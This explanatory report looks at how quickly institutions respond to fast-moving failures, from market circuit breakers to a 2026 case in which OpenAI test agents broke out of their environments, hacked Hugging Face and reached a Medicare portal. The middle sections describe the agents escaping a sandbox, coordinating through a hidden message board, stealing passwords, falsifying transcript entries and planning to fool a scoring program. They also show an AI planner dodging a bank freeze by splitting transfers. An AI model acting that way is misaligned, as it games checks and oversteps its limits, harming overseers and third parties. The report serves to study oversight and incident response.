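Price and trading volume are reasonable stock market measures, but Sandberg warns that they can miss subtler changes, such as shares that used to move independently starting to rise and fall together. He also thinks circuit breakers can create a false sense of security, since they stop only the events their designers described.

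### Whether breakers work

The five-second pause of 2010 is the most encouraging case. Slides from a joint meeting by the SEC and CFTC (2010) date the start of the rebound to that pause. The fund company's program kept selling for about five more minutes while the price rose, so the rebound didn't depend on the seller finishing. The pause probably gave buyers' programs time to place new orders, since five seconds is hardly enough for a person to read the screen. But this is a single case, and nobody can know whether the price would have recovered without the pause.

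Longer halts have a mixed record. American exchanges halted trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, as investors reacted to the spread of COVID-19. The S&P 500 still closed down 9.5% on one of those days and 12% on another. A pause can correct a shortage of buyers but not bad news, so these falls don't mean that the halts failed. The halts gave people time to think, and trading resumed without the absurd prices of 2010.

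In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, trading resumed after the first halt and reached the second limit about a minute later. The whole trading day, including the halt, lasted less than half an hour. The authorities suspended the breaker that evening, in its first week. Many investors had apparently hurried to sell before the second limit stopped them from trading, a pattern known as the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically how a breaker can increase price swings as the market approaches its limit.

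Many small circuit breakers can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. A fund's value depends on the shares it holds, so when some of those shares stopped trading, investors found it harder to tell what the fund was worth.

### What would change with a planning system

Knight's failure could happen in almost the same way with an AI system. If staff have no authority to disconnect a system until they have found the cause, they will lose time whether the cause is an old trading function or a sophisticated plan. Deciding in advance would be valuable here too. The reassuring part of the Slammer case does not apply to an AI system that can plan, because it could look for another route if one were blocked.

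A planner could also learn the trigger. Suppose a bank freezes any account that sends more than $10,000 in a day. A fast but narrow program with a fault would soon exceed the limit and trigger a freeze. A planner that knew the rule could send $9,900 from each of 100 accounts and move $990,000 without triggering one. Human planning is enough for this kind of evasion, which criminals already use to stay under bank reporting limits. It was also enough for Sarao's spoofing, which worked differently, by showing other traders' programs a false picture of demand.

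An adversary might trip a circuit breaker on purpose. A trading halt stops everyone, including a rival who urgently needs to sell, and shutting down a hospital's network could do more harm than the intrusion that prompted it. The planner also keeps thinking during the pause. At 100 times human speed, the five-second halt of 2010 would give it the equivalent of more than eight minutes of human thinking time, and a 15-minute halt would give it about 25 hours. A pause therefore helps the defenders only if they use it to change something the planner can't undo by thinking, such as its access to money or machines.

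Keeping the limit secret, or varying it at random, makes it harder to avoid. But honest customers then can't tell which payments will go through, and a patient adversary can find the approximate limit with small test payments. A cap on the total that can leave all the bank's accounts in an hour is harder to get around, because dividing the money among 100 accounts doesn't help the adversary. The bank has to set that cap high enough for its busiest ordinary hour, so an adversary could still take the difference between ordinary payments and the cap every hour until somebody noticed.

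## Case reports from the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was running as part of a test broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents chose their own methods, whereas Knight's trading software and the Slammer worm could only follow rules that their programmers had written. OpenAI took nine days to find out that its agents were responsible.

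The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an AI model can exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it in closed environments, with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could all fetch software from one shared internal store. Previously unknown flaws in that store let them get out of the closed environments.

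### A timeline of the incidents

The first four rows of the table come mainly from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The company had already described parts of the story at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| Agents' action | Duration | First detection | Disclosure | Response |
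|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents leave one another messages in the software store and use it to reach the internet | 12 May to 5 July | An OpenAI team, around 26 May | By 5 August | The activity continues into July |
| They take administrator control of the store | 26 June to 5 July | An automatic alert on 27 June | By 5 August | OpenAI lets the test continue, then takes the store offline on 5 July |
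| They break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | Hugging Face locks them out on 13 July and reports the attack to law enforcement |
| They take control of servers inside OpenAI | Several hours on 19 July | An automatic alert the same day | By 5 August | OpenAI starts stopping the test five and a half hours after the alert |
| They access a government portal for Medicare, a public health insurance scheme | 18 June | OpenAI, in August | OpenAI tells the government on 10 September | A parliamentary hearing on 6 October |

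Breaches by Anthropic's models began in April, and the company disclosed them on 30 July. A May incident involving Google's Gemini models was not confirmed until September.

### How the agents worked together

The fullest outside account of the Hugging Face attack is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove confidential details from the report.

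OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on its own task. Roughly 1,200 of them discovered they could leave messages for one another in the software store. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, the total was over 70,000 messages and files. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 15 working weeks to review them all.

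The agents soon divided the work. One with little computing budget left passed its notes to another that had the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent then sent hundreds of assignments to others, making some of them recruiters. The recruiters looked for agents near the end of their budgets and urged them to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but might produce useful information for the rest. Some of the agents that agreed crashed and never reported back.

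On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to read private data from a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours, over 90% took part in the attack.

METR concludes that the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. This is good evidence for the value of parallel capacity and of shared notes that outlast the agent that wrote them, but it is little evidence about serial speed. The group also made elementary mistakes. For example, several agents tried to predict the next restart of their environments from a handful of cases, and persuaded others to hurry their experiments for a restart that didn't come.

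### The apparent motive

Each ExploitGym task hides a short piece of data, called a flag, which the agent has to retrieve by using a particular security flaw. Some tasks can't be solved this way, so an honest agent must fail. The 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's internal tests, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood investigator, reports that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours. They could work out the flag for any task without exploiting the intended flaw. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scoring program would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the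 program.

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. It had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scoring program, 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help the other agents. METR didn't have time to check these classifications closely.

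As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to defeat. The agents could have earned perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, hundreds of them worked for days on a false assumption, which each newcomer picked up from the message board. The scoring program gave them almost no feedback, and without it, a great deal of extra thinking didn't correct the mistake.

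Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few raised ethical doubts, but they rarely stopped. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents still caused harm by taking passwords and copying private code.

### Which stage was slow

The Hugging Face case is detailed enough to separate the four stages of a response. Attribution (finding out who was responsible) is part of understanding, but it caused enough trouble to be treated separately here.

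| Interval | Length | Slow stage | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first sighting of agents' messages and internet access (26 May) to the store's shutdown (5 July) | 40 days | Understanding | Those in charge of incident response didn't see what the messages meant |
| From the alert of 27 June to the shutdown | 8 days | Deciding | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
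| From the agents' return to the internet (8 July) to OpenAI's alert of 19 July | 11 days | Noticing | OpenAI mostly monitored model reasoning in other kinds of work |
| From the first commands run on a Hugging Face server (11 July) to the lockout (13 July) | About 2 days | Noticing | The attack came at a weekend |
| From the lockout to the discovery that OpenAI's agents were responsible (20 July) | 7 days | Attributing | Each company had part of the evidence |
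| From the alert of 19 July to the first steps to stop the test | 5.5 hours | Understanding and deciding | Staff first had to trace an unusual alert to the test |

The decision of 27 June is the clearest human failure. Unlike Knight Capital's staff, who kept a faulty system running because they couldn't find the cause, OpenAI's responders traced the suspicious activity to its source, ExploitGym. They also saw that agents were using the software store to exchange messages, but the test continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI both missed warnings and failed to act on them.

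However, stopping the test that day might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use crashed it. It rebuilt the store, fixed the flaw it knew about and resumed its security tests on 7 July. Shortly after midnight the agents were back on the internet, having found another flaw, and they soon had a new message board. OpenAI had repaired the software without recognising that its agents had learned to look for such flaws and share what they found.

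Hugging Face's delay was much shorter. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI system that sorts security warnings detected the attack. Afterwards, the company changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that its weekend cover had been weaker, although the disclosure doesn't give the exact time anyone first saw a warning.

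Hugging Face's lockout also wasn't the main reason the attack faded. At around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including those METR identified as the most important coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process shut them down, but doesn't know which. By the time Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July, activity had already fallen sharply.

Identifying the AI model behind the attack took another week. Hugging Face didn't know which model it was when it announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files that their agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental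 attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the story.

The name of an OpenAI server had also turned up in Hugging Face's investigation. If the two companies had compared their evidence on 17 July, they might have found the connection three days sooner.

### Whether speed caused the delays

The agents' pace was less unusual than their number. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later Hugging Face timeline of about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. A human team could work at that rate for a while, but few would keep it up for four days and nights.

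Speed mattered more once the agents were inside. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one of Hugging Face's servers to having administrator access to several groups of servers. At a tenth of the speed, this would have taken over five days. By the time of the lockout, they would have got about as far as they actually did in the first four and a half hours. They would still have collected several passwords and keys, but probably not have gained administrator access yet.

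The events of 19 July are stronger evidence. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 the agents had read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool. At 15:59 they gained full control of one of the underlying servers. Staff began to stop the test at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. That is quick for people who have to work out what an unfamiliar alert means, but the agents did most of their damage in that time.

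Speed therefore helps to explain how much harm the agents did during the short delays, but it doesn't explain the long delays. If the agents had been ten times slower, OpenAI's on-call staff would still have faced the same choice on 27 June, and Hugging Face and OpenAI would have had the same trouble connecting their investigations.

Unread transcripts were a bigger problem than incomplete or falsified ones. OpenAI had kept the transcripts, in which many agents openly described their plans to cheat. METR had to work without the times of individual actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified in small experiments. But the main difficulty was length, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At a normal reading speed, a person would need about 104 hours to read a two-million-token transcript, and almost 68 working years to read 1,300 of that length.

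An institution facing this much material needs AI to read it. Hugging Face says its AI agents analysed the attack in hours rather than the usual days. It first had to switch to a model it could run itself, because the safety filters on commercial models blocked requests that contained real attack commands. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of AI analysis and found it unreliable. One AI agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught these errors but expect they missed others.

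OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The company made this judgement after it knew what to look for, so the system may do less well against something new. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On 27 June, before this change, the test kept running.

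OpenAI's test made the incident worse by giving agents tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, large budgets to keep trying, and a shared service with weaknesses. Part of the problem came from training, when models had received rewards after breaking out of bounds to complete a task. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the incident as much a failure of alignment (the models' aims and conduct) as of security.

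The first disclosures in the Hugging Face case came quickly. Hugging Face went public three days after the lockout, and OpenAI disclosed its own role a day after discovering it. More detail took longer. OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation both appeared on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. METR's researchers had been at OpenAI for only six of those days. METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

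In the Medicare case the delays were far longer. The government learned of the access after 84 days. OpenAI discovered it in August, between 44 and 74 days after it happened, and then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. Noticing the access therefore took more than half of the 84 days. The parliamentary hearing followed 26 days after the government was told, or 110 days after the access. Slower agents would hardly have shortened these delays. Even if the access had taken a week, OpenAI would still have needed more than a month after that to notice it.

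In the Anthropic and Gemini cases, public confirmation came about three to five months after the event. The dates alone don't show whether the developers were slow to notice or slow to disclose. Either way, the delay is much too long for the agents' speed to be a likely cause.

### Few cases, and a narrow kind of planning

These cases are a poor sample. The table can't include incidents that nobody has noticed yet, which makes institutions look faster than they are. It may also be missing incidents that companies stopped early and never mentioned, which would make institutions look slower than they are.

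Most of the cases also come from tests. OpenAI reports that its agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and tools it uses in ChatGPT. The company ran that experiment itself, after the incident, but the direction of the effect is plausible. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that was trained to be unusually persistent and that OpenAI never intended to release.

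None of the evidence shows agents pursuing a long-term plan against an institution. They were trying to pass a test, and they stopped searching Hugging Face's servers when they found nothing useful there about the scoring. OpenAI found little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automatic graders. METR's investigators saw the same pattern, although they weren't asked to determine whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

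In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of those investigators still considers the attack a major warning and adds that it "might be the last one we get". One reason to take that view seriously is that the agents planned against an examiner. They predicted what it would check, prepared false evidence for it and gave up some of their own chances so that others could learn more about it. They were wrong about how the examiner worked, but a government agency that publishes its procedures would be easier to predict.

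## Records of how long institutions take, and ways to change it

A government agency is easy to predict partly because it takes so long to change its procedures. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Two hobbits are trying to rouse him against an army already cutting down his forest. The comparison fits only some institutions. Public records show governments responding to one problem in two days and to another in seven years.

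### From two days to seven years

| Response | Clock starts | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for depositors at Silicon Valley Bank | The bank fails, 10 March 2023 | US authorities promise to cover every deposit, 12 March 2023 | 2 days |
| Trading halts for single American shares | Share prices crash, 6 May 2010 | The SEC approves the halts, 10 June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| SB 315, an Illinois law on AI | The governor signs it, July 2026 | Audits begin, 2028 | At least 17 months |
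| The European Union's AI Act | The European Commission proposes it, 21 April 2021 | It enters into force, 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| The same Act's duties for some high-risk systems | As above | They take effect, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | 6 years 7 months and 7 years 3 months |

The table measures the two emergencies from the event itself but the laws only from a written proposal or a signed bill, so the laws were even slower than it suggests. It also leaves out the slow supervision before the bank failed. A review by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found that its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank when it failed. They had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but had not forced it to correct them.

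The AI Act shows how much a technology can change while lawmakers negotiate. The Commission's draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and lawmakers then added rules for these models. Those rules first applied in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release.

The first duties for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. A law postponing them by 16 months took effect six days before that date. If the length of tasks that AI agents can finish kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 22-fold during the postponement.

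Fixed schedules can delay even urgent decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the first COVID vaccine in the US. The Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on authorising it almost a month after the trial results came out. The agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead, so the notice rule may account for about half of the wait. Announcing a provisional date during the trial might have saved much of that time.

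### Why some responses are quick

Institutions tend to respond quickly when they already have the authority to act, people agree on the facts, few people have to decide, and a mistake would be easy to reverse.

The first three conditions held for Silicon Valley Bank. Depositors had tried to withdraw $42 billion on the day before it failed, and nobody disputed that they were fleeing. Under a 1991 law, the government could cover every deposit without a vote in Congress if the Treasury secretary and two small boards agreed. But the guarantee was hard to reverse, because the government couldn't ask depositors for the money back. Officials went ahead because a run on other banks on Monday morning would have been hard to reverse too. The decision to act therefore depends on how the harm from a mistaken action compares with the harm from waiting.

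The SEC's trading halts met all four conditions. The SEC already had the power to approve exchanges' rules, and trading records proved that some shares had sold for a penny. The new rule stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. It began as a trial that would lapse in December 2010 unless the SEC renewed it. The SEC approved it without waiting to understand the cause of the crash, almost four months before its staff published their full explanation. A more refined rule, which triggered the many halts of August 2015, didn't replace it until 2013.

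None of the conditions held for the AI Act. The European Parliament and a large majority of 27 governments had to agree on new powers, and they disagreed about which systems were dangerous. Companies would also spend years adapting their products to the law.

In a nuclear alert, the decision can be quick because an American president already has the authority to order a launch alone, even though the facts may be uncertain and nobody can recall a missile. All four stages of a response have to fit within the missile's flight time, which Sandberg puts at as little as five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. He is particularly concerned about an accidental or unauthorised launch, when leaders would need to consult their advisers and talk to the other side.

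Faster thinking would help only a little here. In five minutes, a system running at 100 times human speed could do more than eight hours of thinking. But if the only evidence is a track on a radar screen and a telephone that nobody answers, it still won't be able to tell whether the launch was an accident. Sandberg suggests that the real limit on the speed of a decision may be how much uncertainty the decision-maker can accept.

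### A century of change in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of technical progress into ten years. It first applies the idea to the past. If everything from 1925 to 2025 had happened ten times faster, the first moon landing would have come in 1929, and the first atomic test about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

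MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to speed up much more than people and institutions do. They compare this to a century in which technology advanced at its usual pace but everybody was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

They expect such a speed-up because AI capacity is growing much faster than human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that computing power for training AI grows 4.5-fold a year, that better algorithms make it three times as effective, and that improvements made after the main training triple the gain again. The combined gain is more than 30-fold a year. They argue that once AI does a large share of the world's research, total effort will grow at a rate closer to AI's. They expect a smaller speed-up in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

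If technology advanced at ten times the usual pace, a law that took as long to agree as the AI Act would come into force after about 33 years' worth of technical change, like a law on the World Wide Web proposed in 1993 and finished in 2026. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that governments can leave every problem to trustworthy superintelligent advisers. Some problems may arise before such advisers exist, and some agreements, such as one to share power, may be possible only while nobody knows who will end up with the most power.

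The argument gives too little weight to the fact that slow institutions also slow technology down. A company can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it or run a reactor without a licence, so a tenfold acceleration in those fields would have to pass through the institutions it was supposed to outrun. The danger is greater where nobody needs permission, as with new software or new methods of fraud.

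The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the policy lag as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly. Governments may commit themselves to rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) relates the lag to the older Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, officials can change its course easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they see the effects, changing course has become expensive. In both dilemmas, officials who could think faster would still lack early evidence of the technology's effects.

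### Whether institutions adapt by themselves

Institutions also change without a central decision, because organisations copy what works elsewhere. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, treats this as a form of evolution in which the rules of successful organisations spread. He uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection. Leaving out changes inside each organisation, it can be written as:

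change in average performance = covariance of copying and performance ÷ average copying

The covariance is large when organisations mostly copy the best performers. Suppose two agencies detect 80% of serious AI incidents within a day and two others detect 40%, for an average of 60%. If new agencies copy the better pair three times as often as the worse pair, they will detect 70% on average.

The equation gives the improvement per round of copying but not the length of a round. If agencies can copy a procedure in a month, they might keep up with quite rapid change. If each one needs a new law first, a round could take three years. Harré's theory therefore explains how institutions could adapt, but it doesn't show that they would adapt in time. He also draws on research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, which suggests that early choices about rules can have lasting effects,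 so a poor first rule could be hard to replace.

There is some evidence that institutions can adapt quickly. Hugging Face and OpenAI both tightened their alert procedures soon after the July attack, and neither needed anyone else's consent to do so. But the attack they learned from did limited damage, and institutions can't count on surviving the first serious failure.

### Measures planned in advance

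If officials plan a response in advance, they only have to notice the emergency and act when it comes. The 1991 banking law is good evidence that this works. Congress settled who could extend a guarantee, and 32 years later officials used that power over a weekend, in a crisis that spread partly through mobile phones.

Amin and colleagues propose a similar approach to releasing AI models. A developer would set several safety conditions in advance, and failing any one of them would block the release. A single average score would be a weaker safeguard, because a model that scored 95, 95 and 20 on three safety tests would average 70 and might pass despite the alarming third result. That reasoning is sound, but the paper is weak evidence about how such rules work in practice. It describes the Hugging Face incident as a case of exposed access tokens and unverified model weights, which doesn't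 match what investigators found.

The main objection to prepared responses is that planners can prepare only for what they foresee. A plan for a bank run is no help when an AI agent starts copying passwords. Planners can reduce this problem by preparing actions that suit many kinds of emergency, such as disconnecting a data centre.

Standing emergency powers are also open to abuse in quiet times. Requiring more people to approve their use makes abuse harder but slows the response. The 1991 law involves two boards and the Treasury secretary, which adds some delay. That process is practical over a weekend, but it would be useless against something that spreads in minutes.

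### Automated enforcement

When an event leaves no time even for a telephone call, a machine has to carry out the rule. Sandberg expects automation to work best for routine decisions with clear criteria, and less well where officials need social judgement. The market halts are the best evidence for automation, since software can measure a price exactly and a halt usually does little lasting harm.

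Sandberg worries most about "algocracy", a term he takes from the legal scholar John Danaher for government by programs whose decisions people can't understand and have little reason to accept as legitimate. He also fears that officials will favour problems a program can process and neglect messier ones that require intelligence.

From 2015, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare recipients' supposed debts by spreading their annual income evenly over the year. This gave wrong results for people whose earnings varied, and they had to prove they didn't owe the money. The scheme could produce demands far faster than staff could check them. The government took about four years to abandon the method, which was unlawful.

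Even an accurate system can create a lot of human work. Suppose a program checks a million bank accounts a day and wrongly freezes 0.1% of them, or 1,000 a day. If an official needs 30 minutes to consider each appeal, the agency needs more than 60 full-time staff to handle them. Without those staff, customers could wait weeks for their money. Automated enforcement is therefore easier to defend when each action is brief and ends automatically, as a five-minute trading halt does.

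### AI help for officials

Officials can also keep up with AI by using it to search records, compare proposed rules and draft replies. This shortens the understanding stage and parts of the deciding stage. In the Hugging Face investigations, AI analysis was fast but sometimes wrong, so people still had to check it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends that governments start building and testing such tools now, and remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use them. But it predicts that the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions will still limit decisions, even with superintelligent advisers. In the vaccine example, doing all the analysis instantly with AI would not have shortened the 15-day notice period.

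Notice periods, hearings and votes give people time to find out what a government plans and object to it. A model that writes 100 tokens a second could draft a 100,000-word bill in about 22 minutes. A legislator would need almost seven hours to read it without a break, and longer to ask constituents what they thought. Legislators could approve it sooner by relying on an AI summary, but voters could then reasonably ask who had made the decision.

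Election timetables can't be hurried either. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections but take control only in January. An AI adviser can help them prepare bills in the meantime, but they still have to wait until January for their majorities.

An agency that relies on AI also has to consider who supplies it. If a regulator uses a model from the company it regulates, the company might be able to infer what the regulator is looking for, or the model might have the same blind spots as the systems under investigation. Using models from several developers would reduce both problems but would cost more.

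### Slowing the systems

The other three remedies are meant to make institutions faster. Governments and companies can also slow the process that institutions have to keep up with. Under the earlier rule about late corrections, if a problem doubled every 14 days instead of every seven, a regulator would have 20 days to respond instead of ten.

Sandberg thinks nobody is likely to control the growth of technology in general, because it is too broad, too useful and too hard to predict. But he considers narrower limits quite possible, such as a required delay before stock market trades. Governments can also fund safety technologies so that they arrive before the dangerous technologies they are meant to control.

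A delay on trades slows a machine's actions. Most of the proposals made in 2026 would instead slow the development of new models, leaving existing models to think and act as quickly as before. Institutions would have more time to prepare for the next system but no more time to deal with an attack by a current one.

### Pauses and promises in 2026

Employees of AI companies called for slower development in an open letter in July 2026. By August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, had compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He pointed out that the companies had not formally agreed to do this. The White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before release, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry body to test them.

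In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He believed that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

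Amodei had seen little use for a pause in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He now argued that an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and that democratic countries coordinate the pace of development and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators that access.

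Anthropic and OpenAI also announced several pauses of their own.

| Announced | Company | What it paused | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Training its latest models for release by trial and reward | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Most training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
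| 30 November | Anthropic | The first main stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

On 29 September, six technology companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. They signed it at most twelve weeks after the July attack, which is quick compared with the AI Act, but a voluntary promise needs far less agreement than a law does.

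The pauses didn't stop new releases. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter on AI, reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November and that OpenAI and Google also had new models out by the 19th. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR's researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

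### A legal waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published two months after the first essay, proposes five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and powers to pace the most advanced models. Amodei still considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

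The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. During that time, a developer could not use a new model to help build a more capable one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it applies to each model that "advances the frontier".

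If every generation of models depends on the one before, a waiting period of w days sets a maximum rate:

generations per year ≤ 365 ÷ w

A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four. If a generation takes 120 days without a wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen it by 12% and a 90-day wait by 75%, or by less if researchers kept working with older models. The wait would matter much more if AI cut the 120 days to ten, because each generation would still take at least 24 days with a 14-day wait and at least 100 with a 90-day wait.

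A 90-day wait would have been long enough for the SEC to approve its trading halts, but not for most legislatures to pass a law, so it would help most where an agency already had the power to act on what it learned. A developer could try to avoid the rule by making each generation a larger advance over the last, or by claiming that a new model didn't advance the frontier.

### How companies could measure the pace

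Companies that agree to slow down need a common measure of progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity, as Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

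A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. Perplexity falls to 2 if that probability rises to one in two. OpenAI has published figures for its own models over time, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

A computer can calculate perplexity exactly. But results are comparable only if companies test their models on the same text, and a model that has already seen the text in training will score too well. OpenAI's figures also describe models before the later stages of training. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that those stages improve models about threefold a year, a company could keep its models' perplexity constant and still make them much more capable.

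### Objections to slowing

Outsiders can't easily check a voluntary pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the training run's original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus. The delay was probably real, since a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk, but that doesn't show how much the delay slowed the company's research. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued.

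Evaluators inside the companies are meant to solve this problem, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they haven't received the full access an employee has, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. He also doubts that audits will achieve much unless somebody can act on a bad result.

Some critics object to the regulator's power instead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who argues that Amodei has a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the rules to favour large companies that can afford many lawyers. This is a reasonable concern about any licensing system, and Anthropic would be one of those large companies. A rule that covered only the most expensive training runs would spare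 most small firms, but it would miss a dangerous model trained cheaply.

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the US. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the lead at 6 to 7 months, and argues that it would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from.

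ChinaTalk estimates that a six-week delay would use up about a fifth of the lead if Chinese companies didn't slow at all, but its analysis suggests the real loss would be smaller. It concludes that limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it, while holding finished models back from release might preserve it. These are estimates of rivals' future behaviour, so they can't settle the question, but they weaken the claim that any slowdown would give China the lead.

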